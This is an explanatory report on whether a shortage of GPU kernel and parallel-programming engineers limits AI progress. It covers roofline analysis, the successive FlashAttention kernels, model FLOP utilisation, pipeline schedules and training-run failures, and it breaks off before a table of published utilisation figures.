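# Scarcity of parallel-programming and low-level optimisation engineers as a constraint on AI progress

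## What do these engineers do, and why might their scarcity slow AI?

Performance engineers make machine-learning code run faster on given hardware. In AI that hardware is mostly accelerators, chips built for massively parallel arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies divide the training of a large model among thousands of these chips, and a chip can do useful arithmetic only once the data it needs has arrived. Most of the job is getting data to every chip on time. Some of these engineers write the small programs that run on a single chip, and others decide how to divide a model across a cluster.

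This work matters to the pace of AI because two laboratories with identical hardware can get quite different amounts of training out of it, depending on how much of the time the chips are busy. The leading laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) pay for their chips even when the chips are idle.

### One training step

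A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the layers to predict each next token. They then work backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error, exchange their results and apply the changes. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, so if an engineer makes the step faster, the run saves that time on every later step.

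Inside a single chip, the step is a long sequence of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, across the chip's many processing units. Each kernel reads its inputs from memory, does its arithmetic and writes the results back for the next kernel. *Kernel Foundry* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that even minor mistakes in a kernel can cause large slowdowns or subtle errors in the results.

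The chip's memory and arithmetic units are separate, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between them. The A100, an older NVIDIA chip used as an example in the company's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, has 108 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and 80 gigabytes of main memory with a bandwidth of about 2 terabytes a second. Each multiprocessor contains Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices quickly, and ordinary cores for everything else.

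Whoever writes a kernel has to cut the operation into pieces that suit this layout, and a small mismatch can make it run much slower. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example in which a kernel on the A100 computes a result matrix in tiles of 256 by 128 numbers. If the matrix has 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns, it divides into exactly 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor, and the chip finishes them in a single round. Adding eight columns raises the count to 117 tiles. The chip then needs a second round, in which nine multiprocessors work and 99 do nothing, so the running time roughly doubles for about half a percent more output. NVIDIA's library of ready-made kernels reduces such jumps by choosing among several tile sizes, but engineers had to write that library, and someone still has to notice when a model's dimensions fit it badly.

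### Dividing the step among chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would take far too long to train it. *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, lists four main ways to divide the work among chips: data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism.

Data parallelism gives every chip, or every group of chips, its own full copy of the model and a different share of the examples. At the end of each step, the chips average the corrections they computed, so the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism splits each layer, so that each chip holds a slice of the layer's matrices and computes part of the result. The chips have to swap partial results inside every layer, many times per step, so engineers usually confine this form to chips with very fast links between them.

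Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on successive chips, and each batch passes through the chips in order. The last chips sit idle until data reaches them, so engineers split the batch into smaller portions to shorten the wait. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Different chips hold different sub-networks, and each token is sent to the chips that hold the ones selected for it. If too many tokens go to the same chip, it is overloaded while others sit idle.

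Large runs usually combine several of these. The aim is what the JAX textbook calls strong scaling, in which doubling the chips doubles the throughput. But each added chip also adds communication, and according to Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a model stops scaling well once communication takes longer than computation. How to avoid this depends on the model's shape, the number of chips and the speed of each link, so an arrangement that works well on one cluster may work badly on another.

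### The roofline rule

How fast a kernel could possibly run is easier to work out than how to make it run that fast. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple model that engineers still use. It needs one property of the operation, its arithmetic intensity: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) that it does for each byte moved to or from memory. Teaching slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2025) put the rule in this form:

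attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The rule assumes that the chip can move data and compute at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long an operation takes. On a graph of speed against intensity, the rule gives a slope that turns into a flat line, hence the name. Operations on the slope are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed them up. Operations under the flat part are compute-bound.

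Take Rubin, the GPU in the Vera Rubin systems that NVIDIA now has in full production. The data sheet from NVIDIA lists 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) for 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second. Dividing one by the other gives the crossover: an operation has to do about 208 FLOP for every byte it moves, or the arithmetic units will run short of data. (The page for HGX servers from NVIDIA still carries a preliminary bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, which would put the crossover nearer 182.)

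Multiplying two large matrices takes far more arithmetic than adding them, but moves the same amount of data. Suppose the matrices have n rows and n columns and are stored as 16-bit numbers of two bytes each. Either operation reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes, if each number crosses the memory link once. Multiplication takes n multiplications and about n additions for each of the n² results, or about 2n³ FLOP in total, so its intensity is about n/3 FLOP per byte. Addition takes one FLOP per result, so its intensity is 1/6 FLOP per byte for matrices of any size.

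With n at 8,192, each operation moves about 400 megabytes, which takes Rubin 21 microseconds. The multiplication has an intensity of 2,730, far above the crossover. It needs 1.1 trillion FLOP, which takes 275 microseconds at peak speed, so moving the data doesn't slow it down. The addition needs only 67 million FLOP, which the chip could in principle finish in 17 nanoseconds, but moving the data still takes 21 microseconds. The addition therefore runs at 3.2 teraFLOP/s, or 0.08% of the chip's peak.

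That percentage overstates the contrast a little, because the peak is for the Tensor Cores and an element-wise addition runs on the ordinary cores. If those cores can roughly reach the 130 teraFLOP/s that the data sheet lists for 32-bit arithmetic, the addition still uses only about 2.5% of their capacity. Engineers can speed it up by moving less data, rather than by optimising the arithmetic. For example, they can fuse the addition into the kernel that produced one of the matrices, so that the matrix doesn't have to be written to memory and read back.

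Matrix multiplications can be memory-bound too, when one dimension is small. Another example in NVIDIA's matrix guide, a product with dimensions 8,192, 128 and 8,192, has an intensity of only 124 and could reach at most 60% of Rubin's peak. In a language model, the small dimension is often the number of tokens that a copy of the model processes together. According to a rule of thumb in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the DeepMind textbook, a copy running on Google's TPU v5e must process more than about 240 tokens at a time for its 16-bit multiplications to be compute-bound. On a GPU such as the H100, the threshold is closer to 300.

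The threshold varies a good deal from chip to chip:

| Chip | Peak, 16-bit (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Crossover (FLOP per byte) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | JAX |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | NVIDIA |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 0.82 | 240 | JAX |
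| Google TPU v6e | 910 | 1.6 | 569 | JAX |

An engineer would find that an operation with an intensity of 250 is compute-bound on Rubin but memory-bound on the H100.

Low-precision formats, which store numbers in fewer bits, move the threshold again. Rubin's listed peak for training in 8-bit formats is 17.5 petaFLOP/s, more than four times its 16-bit peak. Bandwidth stays the same, so the threshold rises by the same factor, to about 911 FLOP per byte. Storing each number in one byte instead of two only doubles the intensity of a multiplication, so reaching the advertised speed requires larger matrices or a kernel that reuses data better.

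The roofline gives only an upper limit on a program's speed. According to the JAX textbook, the H100 and its successor, the B200, usually achieve no more than 80–85% of their claimed peak, while TPUs get closer to 95%. An operation may also be too small to occupy the chip, in which case neither bandwidth nor arithmetic is the limit. The textbook's introduction says a careless program can run at as little as a tenth of the chip's rated speed when the chip is held up moving parameters.

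The same reasoning applies to the links between chips, which are much slower than the links to memory. In a worked example from JAX, two TPUs share a matrix multiplication. Each computes half of every sum, and then they exchange these partial sums. Each chip does 197 teraFLOP/s but can send only 45 gigabytes a second to the other. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the dimension along which the engineers split the matrices exceeds about 8,755. Below that, both chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and faster kernels would only increase the waiting time.

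### From one kernel to a whole run

For a whole training run, engineers often summarise the outcome in one number, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into arithmetic the model actually requires:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The 6 is an approximation for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The forward pass through the layers uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. The count excludes comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that leading models have shifted to a mixture-of-experts design. For these models, engineers count only the parameters that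 are active for each token.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 Rubin GPUs train a dense model of 70 billion parameters at 4 million tokens a second. Training at that speed requires 1.68 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the chips' theoretical peak is 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the MFU is 42%. Raising it to 50% would finish the same run in 84% of the time on the same chips.

Comparing the MFU figures that laboratories publish requires checking which peak each laboratory divided by. The imaginary run would score under 10% against Rubin's 8-bit peak, and that would be the correct figure if the run did its multiplications in 8 bits. NVIDIA's headline 16-bit peak for the H100 applies only when a fixed fraction of the matrix entries are zero, which is not the case in ordinary training. The usable peak is half as high, as the JAX textbook points out, so dividing by the headline number halves the MFU.

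Gains on single kernels do not carry over to the whole run in full. Amdahl's law states how much of them survives. If a part of a job takes a share p of the total time, and an engineer makes that part s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 20% of a program's running time makes the whole program 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make it only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80% of the work takes as long as before. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* gives the example of a program that can run 90% on a GPU, which becomes at most ten times as fast however fast the GPU is. In a neural network described in NVIDIA slides, a sixfold speedup of the layers with the most arithmetic made the whole model less than twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, those layers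 must have taken less than 60% of the original time.

This is why the work starts with measurement. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*, the manual for the company's GPU programming platform, recommends that developers find where a program spends its time and estimate the largest possible gain from speeding up those parts before they rewrite anything. An engineer needs to understand the chip to rewrite a kernel, and the whole run, including the network, to choose which kernel is worth rewriting. Someone who understands only one of the two can spend a month on a kernel that hardly matters.

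### The claim in three links

Writers on this field often describe such engineers as a bottleneck. Harvard Edge's *From CPU Transparency to GPU Complexity*, a post for a university course in autumn 2025, describes the problem as "too few GPU optimization experts for too much demand". Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, argue that the speed and cost of an AI system often depend more on the quality of its kernels than on the peak speed of its hardware. They call kernel engineering "non-scalable", because a kernel written for one chip and one workload is hard to reuse on another.

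For the scarcity of these engineers to slow AI progress, three things have to be true together:

1. The skill changes how much useful computation a laboratory gets from its chips, and with it the laboratory's effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and software).
2. Few people have the skill, compared with the number that the laboratories need.
3. Money and engineering cannot quickly make up the shortage, whether through higher pay, training, compilers, shared code or AI systems that write kernels themselves.

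Each step in this argument can fail separately. Expert tuning might greatly speed up single kernels but add little to the speed of a whole run, because Amdahl's law limits the overall gain according to the share of time those kernels take. The experts might be rare in the wider labour market but numerous enough for a handful of laboratories, since a kernel that one person has written can run on every chip a company owns. Or the shortage might be serious today but disappear within a couple of years, if software takes over the work faster than new chips and new models create more of it.

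## How much speed does an expert gain on a single operation?

The best-documented case of expert kernel work is attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. Since 2022, a small group of engineers has written four versions of an attention kernel called FlashAttention. They published the code for each version and measured how close it came to the chip's peak speed.

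### Why plain attention is slow

For every token, the model computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the chip multiplies its query with the keys of the other tokens, which gives one score per pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The token's new representation is the weighted average of the values. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

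Attention computes N² scores per head for N tokens. The plain version uses three kernels. The first multiplies queries by keys and writes the N-by-N table of scores to main memory. The second reads that table, applies softmax and writes the resulting weights to another table of the same size. The third reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. At 8,192 tokens and two bytes per number, each table takes up 134 megabytes, and the chip moves a table of that size to or from main memory four times. The queries, keys, values and results total only about 8 megabytes if each vector has 128 numbers.

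By the roofline rule, most of this work is memory-bound, because softmax does very little arithmetic for each number it reads. Before 2022, many researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. But according to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), many of those methods ran no faster in practice, because they ignored the time spent reading and writing memory.

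### Tiles and running totals

The FlashAttention kernel never writes the table of attention scores to main memory. It loads a tile of queries and a tile of keys and values into shared memory, which sits inside each multiprocessor. It then computes the scores for that tile, uses them immediately and discards them. On the A100, shared memory holds only 192 kilobytes per multiprocessor but is about ten times as fast as main memory.

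Softmax makes this difficult. Each weight depends on the sum over a whole row of scores, and the kernel has seen only part of the row. Programs also subtract the largest score in the row before they take exponentials, since the numbers could otherwise grow too large to store, and the kernel doesn't know the largest score yet either. The solution is to keep three running figures for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted total of the values so far (O). After each new tile, the kernel updates them:

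m′ = the larger of m and the largest score in the tile

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + the tile's sum of e^(score − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) × O + the tile's sum of e^(score − m′) × value

The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the old totals whenever a larger score appears. After the last tile, the kernel divides O by ℓ.

For example, suppose a query has four scores, 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the matching values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. This example uses powers of 2 instead of e to keep the arithmetic simple. The first tile holds the scores 1 and 3. Subtracting the largest score, 3, from each gives the exponentials 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁰ = 1. Their sum is 1.25, and the weighted total is 0.25 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 22.5. The second tile holds the scores 2 and 4. The largest score is now 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum and weighted total by 2^(3 − 4), or one half, before it adds the new terms.

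| Step | m | ℓ | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | 3 | 1.25 | 22.5 |
| Old totals corrected for the new maximum | 4 | 0.625 | 11.25 |
| After the second tile | 4 | 1.875 | 58.75 |

The result is 58.75 / 1.875 = 31.33, the same as using all four scores at once. So the method gives exactly the same answer as plain attention.

Dao and colleagues timed both versions on an A100, with the dimensions of a GPT-2 model and texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention cut the memory traffic of the forward and backward passes from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It was 5.7 times as fast even though it did 13% more arithmetic, which came from recomputing the scores in the backward pass instead of storing them. A survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), puts the usual speedup lower, at two to three times over the standard version in PyTorch, the most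 common framework for building models.

Dao and colleagues also proved that their method's memory traffic grows with N²d²/M, where d is the length of each query and M is the size of the on-chip memory. They showed that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every M, so engineers writing later kernels had to gain speed in other ways.

### Twice the speed from the same chip

The first FlashAttention kernel reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak throughput, while good matrix multiplication kernels reach 80–90%, according to *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023). Dao wrote the second version alone and roughly doubled the speed, reaching up to 73% of peak in the forward pass and 63% in the backward pass.

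The A100 was the same as before, so the gain came entirely from a better division of the work. The first kernel gave each head of each text to one multiprocessor. That works well for many short texts, but a single long text in a model with 32 heads would leave 76 of the 108 multiprocessors idle. The new kernel also divides the text itself. (Dao credits this idea to Phil Tillet, who had used it in an implementation of his own.)

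Inside each multiprocessor, threads work in groups of 32 called warps. In the first version, each warp held a slice of the keys and values, so the warps had to write partial results to shared memory and add them up. Dao gave each warp a slice of the queries instead, so the warps no longer had to combine their results. He also removed arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. The A100 does 312 teraFLOP/s in its Tensor Cores but only 19.5 in its ordinary cores, so one operation outside the multiplications takes as much time as 16 inside them. For example, the second version divides by ℓ once at the end, as in the formulas above, instead of after every tile.

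### Why the H100 needed a new kernel

When Dao ran the same code on the H100, the A100's successor, it reached 335 teraFLOP/s at best. That was only about one and a half times its speed on the A100, although the H100's peak is more than three times as high. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) puts the code's utilisation of the H100 at 35%.

The H100 has a separate unit that copies data between main and shared memory, and its Tensor Cores can run while other parts of the chip do other work. FlashAttention-2 used neither feature. It issued the older chip's instructions and waited for each step to finish before starting the next.

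Waiting wasted time because the exponentials in softmax are slow to compute. A separate unit computes them at 3.9 teraFLOP/s, while the Tensor Cores multiply matrices at 989 teraFLOP/s. With lists of 128 numbers, attention needs 512 times as many multiplication FLOP as exponentials, but the exponential unit is about 256 times slower, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. A kernel that did one after the other would leave the Tensor Cores idle a third of the time.

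Shah and colleagues had some warps only load data and the others take turns, so that one group computes softmax while another multiplies matrices. They also overlapped softmax and matrix multiplication within each group. In one test, the kernel ran at 661 teraFLOP/s with both techniques, and removing either one alone made it 12–14% slower. The kernel's highest speed was 740 teraFLOP/s, or 75% of the hardware's peak, and its forward pass was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2's.

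Using 8-bit numbers took further work, because the H100's 8-bit instructions accept only one memory layout, and the values in attention are normally stored in the other. Shah and colleagues rearranged the values inside the kernel and scheduled part of that work to run while the Tensor Cores were busy. The 8-bit version reached nearly 1.2 petaFLOP/s.

### Why the B200 needed another

NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 more than doubles the H100's matrix multiplication speed, from about 1 to 2.25 petaFLOP/s. But each multiprocessor still computes 16 exponentials and reads 128 bytes from shared memory per clock cycle. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) calls this asymmetric scaling.

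For an attention tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each with 128 numbers, the two matrix multiplications need 4 × 128³ FLOP. An H100 multiprocessor does 4,096 FLOP per cycle, so they take 2,048 cycles. A B200 multiprocessor does 8,192, so they take 1,024. The 128² exponentials in the softmax take 1,024 cycles on either chip, so on the B200 the softmax takes as long as the multiplications. In the backward pass, shared memory is the limit, because moving the data takes 3,328 cycles and multiplying takes 2,560.

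FlashAttention-3 could not run unchanged on Blackwell because, as Zadouri and colleagues point out, the H100's matrix instructions do not work there. New instructions alone would not have been enough to match FlashAttention-4. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) replaced them in a simulated version of FlashAttention-3, which was still slower than FlashAttention-4 on a simulated B200. The paper's explanation is that Blackwell works better with larger tiles and looser coupling between the stages of the work. No B200 was available for testing, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the cycle counts.

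FlashAttention-4 reduces the load on the exponential unit by using a polynomial to compute 10–25% of the exponentials in the ordinary arithmetic units. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the exponential unit, but the difference practically disappears when the kernel rounds the results to 16 bits, because the rounding error is much larger than either.

Zadouri and colleagues also noticed that most corrections of the running totals are unnecessary. Their kernel corrects them only if the maximum has risen enough to matter, typically by a factor of 256 in the exponentials. In the example above, it would have kept 3 as the maximum and ended with 117.5 / 3.75, which is again 31.33. For the backward pass, they reduced traffic to shared memory by using a new on-chip memory and a mode in which two groups of threads share one multiplication. The kernel reaches up to 1,613 teraFLOP/s,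 or 71% of peak.

### How long each chip waited

| Kernel | Published | Chip (year of release) | Best share of peak | Authors | Delay after the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | mid-2022 | A100 (2020) | 25–40% | 5 | about 2 years |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 (2020) | 73% | 1 | about 3 years |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 (2022) | 75% | 6 | about 2 years |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 (code earlier) | B200 (2025) | 71% | 6 | about a year, less for the code |

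*Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (2025) gives only the years in which the H100 and B200 were released, so the delays are approximate. According to the undated blog post on *FlashAttention-4*, the code was first released eight months before the post. If the post appeared together with the paper, the code dates from about July 2025, the same year as the B200.

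On these figures, the wait has fallen from about three years to less than one. It may have been shorter than public releases suggest. NVIDIA's library, cuDNN, already had an attention kernel for the H100 when FlashAttention-3 came out, and a leading laboratory may have had kernels it never published.

An expert's gain depends heavily on the comparison. FlashAttention-2 is 3 to 10 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, and FlashAttention-3 is up to 16 times as fast. On the B200, the forward pass of FlashAttention-4 is 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language whose compiler handles much of the low-level work, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, which NVIDIA's own specialists wrote. Zadouri and colleagues report in a post that they have since helped NVIDIA adopt some of their techniques, and that the latest cuDNN is about as fast as FlashAttention-4. FlashAttention-3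 was slower than cuDNN from the start in some 8-bit cases.

Further tuning gives smaller gains. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases on the B200. With causal masking, which language models normally use to restrict each token to information from earlier ones, the forward pass was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's and the backward pass was 8% faster.

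A laboratory that installs the free kernels therefore gets nearly all of this speed without a specialist of its own. It needs a specialist when a chip is so new that nobody has published a good kernel for it, or when its models use an operation that nobody else has tuned.

### Eight GPUs, one operation

*Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes a study that tested whether plain matrix multiplication runs near peak speed. This operation is simpler than attention, and every vendor tunes it heavily. The researchers measured the speed of low-precision multiplications of many sizes on eight GPU models from three vendors.

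Some matrix sizes ran close to the theoretical peak speed, while sizes right next to them ran at about half of it or less. Every high-performing GPU in the study showed this irregularity. The researchers found about half a dozen causes, including poorly chosen tile sizes and data that does not line up with the blocks in which the chip fetches memory. The drops can be abrupt, as in the A100 example where eight extra columns doubled the running time. In some cases the kernel itself is probably slow, and in others the library, which holds many kernels, probably picks a poor one for that size.

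The layered memory of modern GPUs underlies these causes. The post describes a kernel its author wrote for an older Sun processor, which ran near peak speed and whose performance he could predict almost exactly. According to the post, nobody can tune for every size that a user might request on a GPU. Engineers have to retune the library for each new GPU family, and they start with the sizes that large customers need, so a laboratory with an unusual model may find its sizes neglected.

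The measurements are probably several years old. *Matrix Product (GEMM) Performance Data from GPUs* (Joubert and Palmer, 2021) contains timings that fit the description and machine-learning models trained on those timings. It covers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, including the V100 and A100. But newer chips fall short in a similar way. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports tests of square matrices on NVIDIA's GB200, which uses Blackwell chips. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows, 8-bit multiplication was 3.27 times as fast as multiplication in a 32-bit-based format, compared with the factor of 4 listed on the data sheet. With 4-bit numbers, the factor was 6.1 instead of 8. The shortfall shrinks as the matrices grow.

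### The Ninja gap

In 2012, Satish, Kim and colleagues at Intel published the best-known study of how much speed expert tuning adds, *Can Traditional Programming Bridge the Ninja Performance Gap for Parallel Computing Applications?* They defined the Ninja gap as the difference in speed between straightforward C or C++ code, written without regard to parallelism, and the best code an expert can produce for the same processor. On a six-core Intel chip, the gap averaged a factor of 24 across a set of demanding numerical programs, with a maximum of 53.

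Most of the gap between ordinary and expert code was easy to close. An ordinary programmer with a good compiler made the code about 18 times as fast through modest, well-known changes, such as storing data in the order the program uses it and working in blocks that fit the fast memory. The expert's code was then 30% faster on average.

The gap between hand-tuned and ordinary compiled code was similarly small on NVIDIA's GPUs some years later. According to *Discovering the Turing T4 GPU Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, a set of slides on an older NVIDIA chip, hand-tuned libraries exceeded 90% of the theoretical limit, while ordinary compiled code for arithmetic-heavy kernels usually came closer to 80%.

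The FlashAttention series only partly fits this pattern. Tiling was the large, well-understood step, like the changes in the Intel study. But later expert work made the operation about twice as fast on the A100 and another 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the H100, far more than the 30% in the Intel study. One reason is that the Intel averages come from an ordinary processor, which hides much of its complexity from the programmer. On accelerators, the programmer controls data movement directly, and each new generation changes which code runs fast. The factor of 24 is also a poor guide to what a laboratory would lose without experts today, since no laboratory runs naive serial code.

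### What the engineer has to know

None of FlashAttention's main techniques was new in 2022. Tiling was standard practice, Milakov and Gimelshein had described the running softmax in 2018, and Rabe and Staats had used it for attention in 2021. Dao and colleagues saw that combining these techniques would keep the table of attention scores out of the GPU's main memory, and wrote a single kernel that did it. Seeing this requires knowing the mathematics of softmax and the memory layout of a GPU, and few courses of study cover both.

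Experts also use numerical analysis to find techniques that a programmer who knew only the hardware wouldn't have thought of. The polynomial in FlashAttention-4 is safe only because its error vanishes in the rounding that follows. For the 8-bit version of FlashAttention-3, Shah and colleagues multiplied queries and keys by the same random rotation, which leaves the scores unchanged but spreads out the few very large numbers that 8-bit formats represent badly. This and a finer choice of scaling factors made the result 2.6 times as accurate as a simpler 8-bit method.

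Much of the remaining work is measurement. The compiler often reorders instructions, which can undo a planned overlap, so Shah and colleagues checked the machine code it produced. Larger tiles and deeper overlap both need registers, the chip's fastest and scarcest storage, and engineers can only tell which use is better by timing the alternatives. *AVO* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for this kind of search, lists deep hardware expertise, broad exploration and repeated debugging and profiling as the requirements for improving on FlashAttention-4.

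Some of the knowledge is hard to find in print. Shah and colleagues thank a team at NVIDIA for helping them understand how to program the H100, and two of the six authors worked there. Only 13 people wrote the four papers, and Dao is the only one who worked on all four.

Some of what these engineers know stays useful longer than the rest. The running softmax has remained in use through every change of chip, and FlashAttention-4 kept its predecessor's alternating schedule. Knowledge of instructions and data layouts lasts for one chip generation at most. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for Blackwell's consumer chip cannot fully exploit the data-centre chip of the same generation, because the two supply data to their Tensor Cores differently. The polynomial may already be becoming unnecessary, because the B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast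 as the B200. For the tile of 128 queries and keys, this reduces the time spent on exponentials from 1,024 cycles to 512. If the tile's multiplications still take 1,024 cycles, engineers will have to look beyond exponentials for the bottleneck.

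## How much computing power does good engineering save on a whole training run?

An attention kernel that reaches 71% of a chip's peak can be part of a training run that reaches only 40% or less. Much of the difference comes from moving data between chips, waiting for slower chips and restarting after failures. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) gives a formula that turns these losses into a cost in hardware:

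hardware computation consumed = model FLOP / (MFU × goodput)

Model FLOP are the operations that training requires in theory, and goodput is the share of time in which the run makes progress instead of recovering from a failure. Doubling model FLOP utilisation (MFU) halves the chip-hours the run needs.

Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, a talk by He, who was then working on PyTorch at Meta. On 16,384 H100s with no interruptions, a run of that size takes 143 days at an MFU of 20%, 71 days at 40% and 52 days at 55%. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, raising MFU from 40% to 55% saves 7.7 million GPU-hours, or about $15 million.

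### Where a cluster loses time

The most obvious loss is communication, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at about 10–15% on 64 GPUs for a common form of data parallelism. The guide recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%. It also recommends requesting machines that are next to each other on the network, because congestion can make a job two to three times slower when it runs on randomly chosen machines in a 512-GPU cluster. These are rules of thumb, and a particular cluster may do much better or worse.

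*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains why communication is harder to overlap with computation in mixture-of-experts models. Enlarging a dense model requires more chips to hold it, but also more arithmetic per token, so communication takes up a smaller share of each training step. Adding sub-networks to a mixture-of-experts model also requires more chips, but each token still passes through the same number of sub-networks. The arithmetic per token therefore hardly grows, and the chips have less to do while data is in transit.

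A slow chip delays all the others, because they have to wait for it whenever the chips synchronise. The problem grows quickly with the size of the cluster. If each of 10,000 chips independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of stalling during a given step, about 63% of steps will contain at least one stall.

### Idle gaps in the pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, the last chips wait at the start of a step until data reaches them, and again at the end, while the backward pass finishes on the earlier chips. The first chips wait in between, until the backward pass gets back to them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the waiting time for several schedules. In the common schedule, 1F1B, each chip alternates between one forward and one backward pass. If the pipeline has P stages, and each portion of the batch takes time F forwards and B backwards, a chip waits for (P − 1)(F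 + B) per step. It works for m(F + B) if the batch has m portions, so

idle fraction = (P − 1) / (m + P − 1)

With 16 stages and 60 portions, the chips are idle for 15/75, or 20%, of the time. With 240 portions, this falls to 15/255, or about 6%. But engineers can't increase the number of portions indefinitely. If they split the same batch into smaller portions, the matrices shrink and multiplying them may become memory-bound. If they use a larger batch instead, the model eventually learns less per token.

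A better schedule shortens the wait without adding more portions. The backward pass calculates the error signal that the previous stage needs, and also how the stage's own parameters should change. The second calculation, which takes time W, is not urgent, so a schedule called ZB1P postpones it until the stage would otherwise be idle. This reduces the wait to (P − 1)(F + B − 2W). If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass and splits its time evenly between the two calculations, the wait is a third as long as before. In the example with 60 portions, the idle fraction drops from 20% to under 8%.

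### Failures and restarts

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 contains one of the most detailed public records of failures in a large training run. Over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned, for example to update firmware, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, including 59% to problems with the GPUs or their memory.

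That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for nearly six years between interruptions, so the individual parts were fairly reliable. The run stopped so often because thousands of chips depended on one another.

Meta still kept the run productive for more than 90% of the time, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. Its engineers reduced the time it took to start the job and to save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which a run can resume. A recorder in PyTorch logged communication between chips, which helped them find the cause when a group of chips hung. They also wrote tools to find chips that were slow but still working. Automation handled most failures, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

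These methods would not be enough for a much larger cluster. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted unexpectedly every half hour. If each interruption still wasted 17 minutes, the cluster would lose more than half its time. Engineers therefore have to speed up recovery each time a laboratory builds a bigger cluster, or design the run so that the other chips can continue when one fails.

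### Published utilisation figures

Few laboratories publish their MFU. Google introduced the measure in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM and also calculated a value for OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta's paper on Llama 3, ByteDance's 2024 paper on its MegaScale training system, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also give figures. The last column of the table multiplies each MFU by the chip's 16-bit peak, except for DeepSeek-V3, where its MFU and the value in that column both follow from the published GPU-hours.

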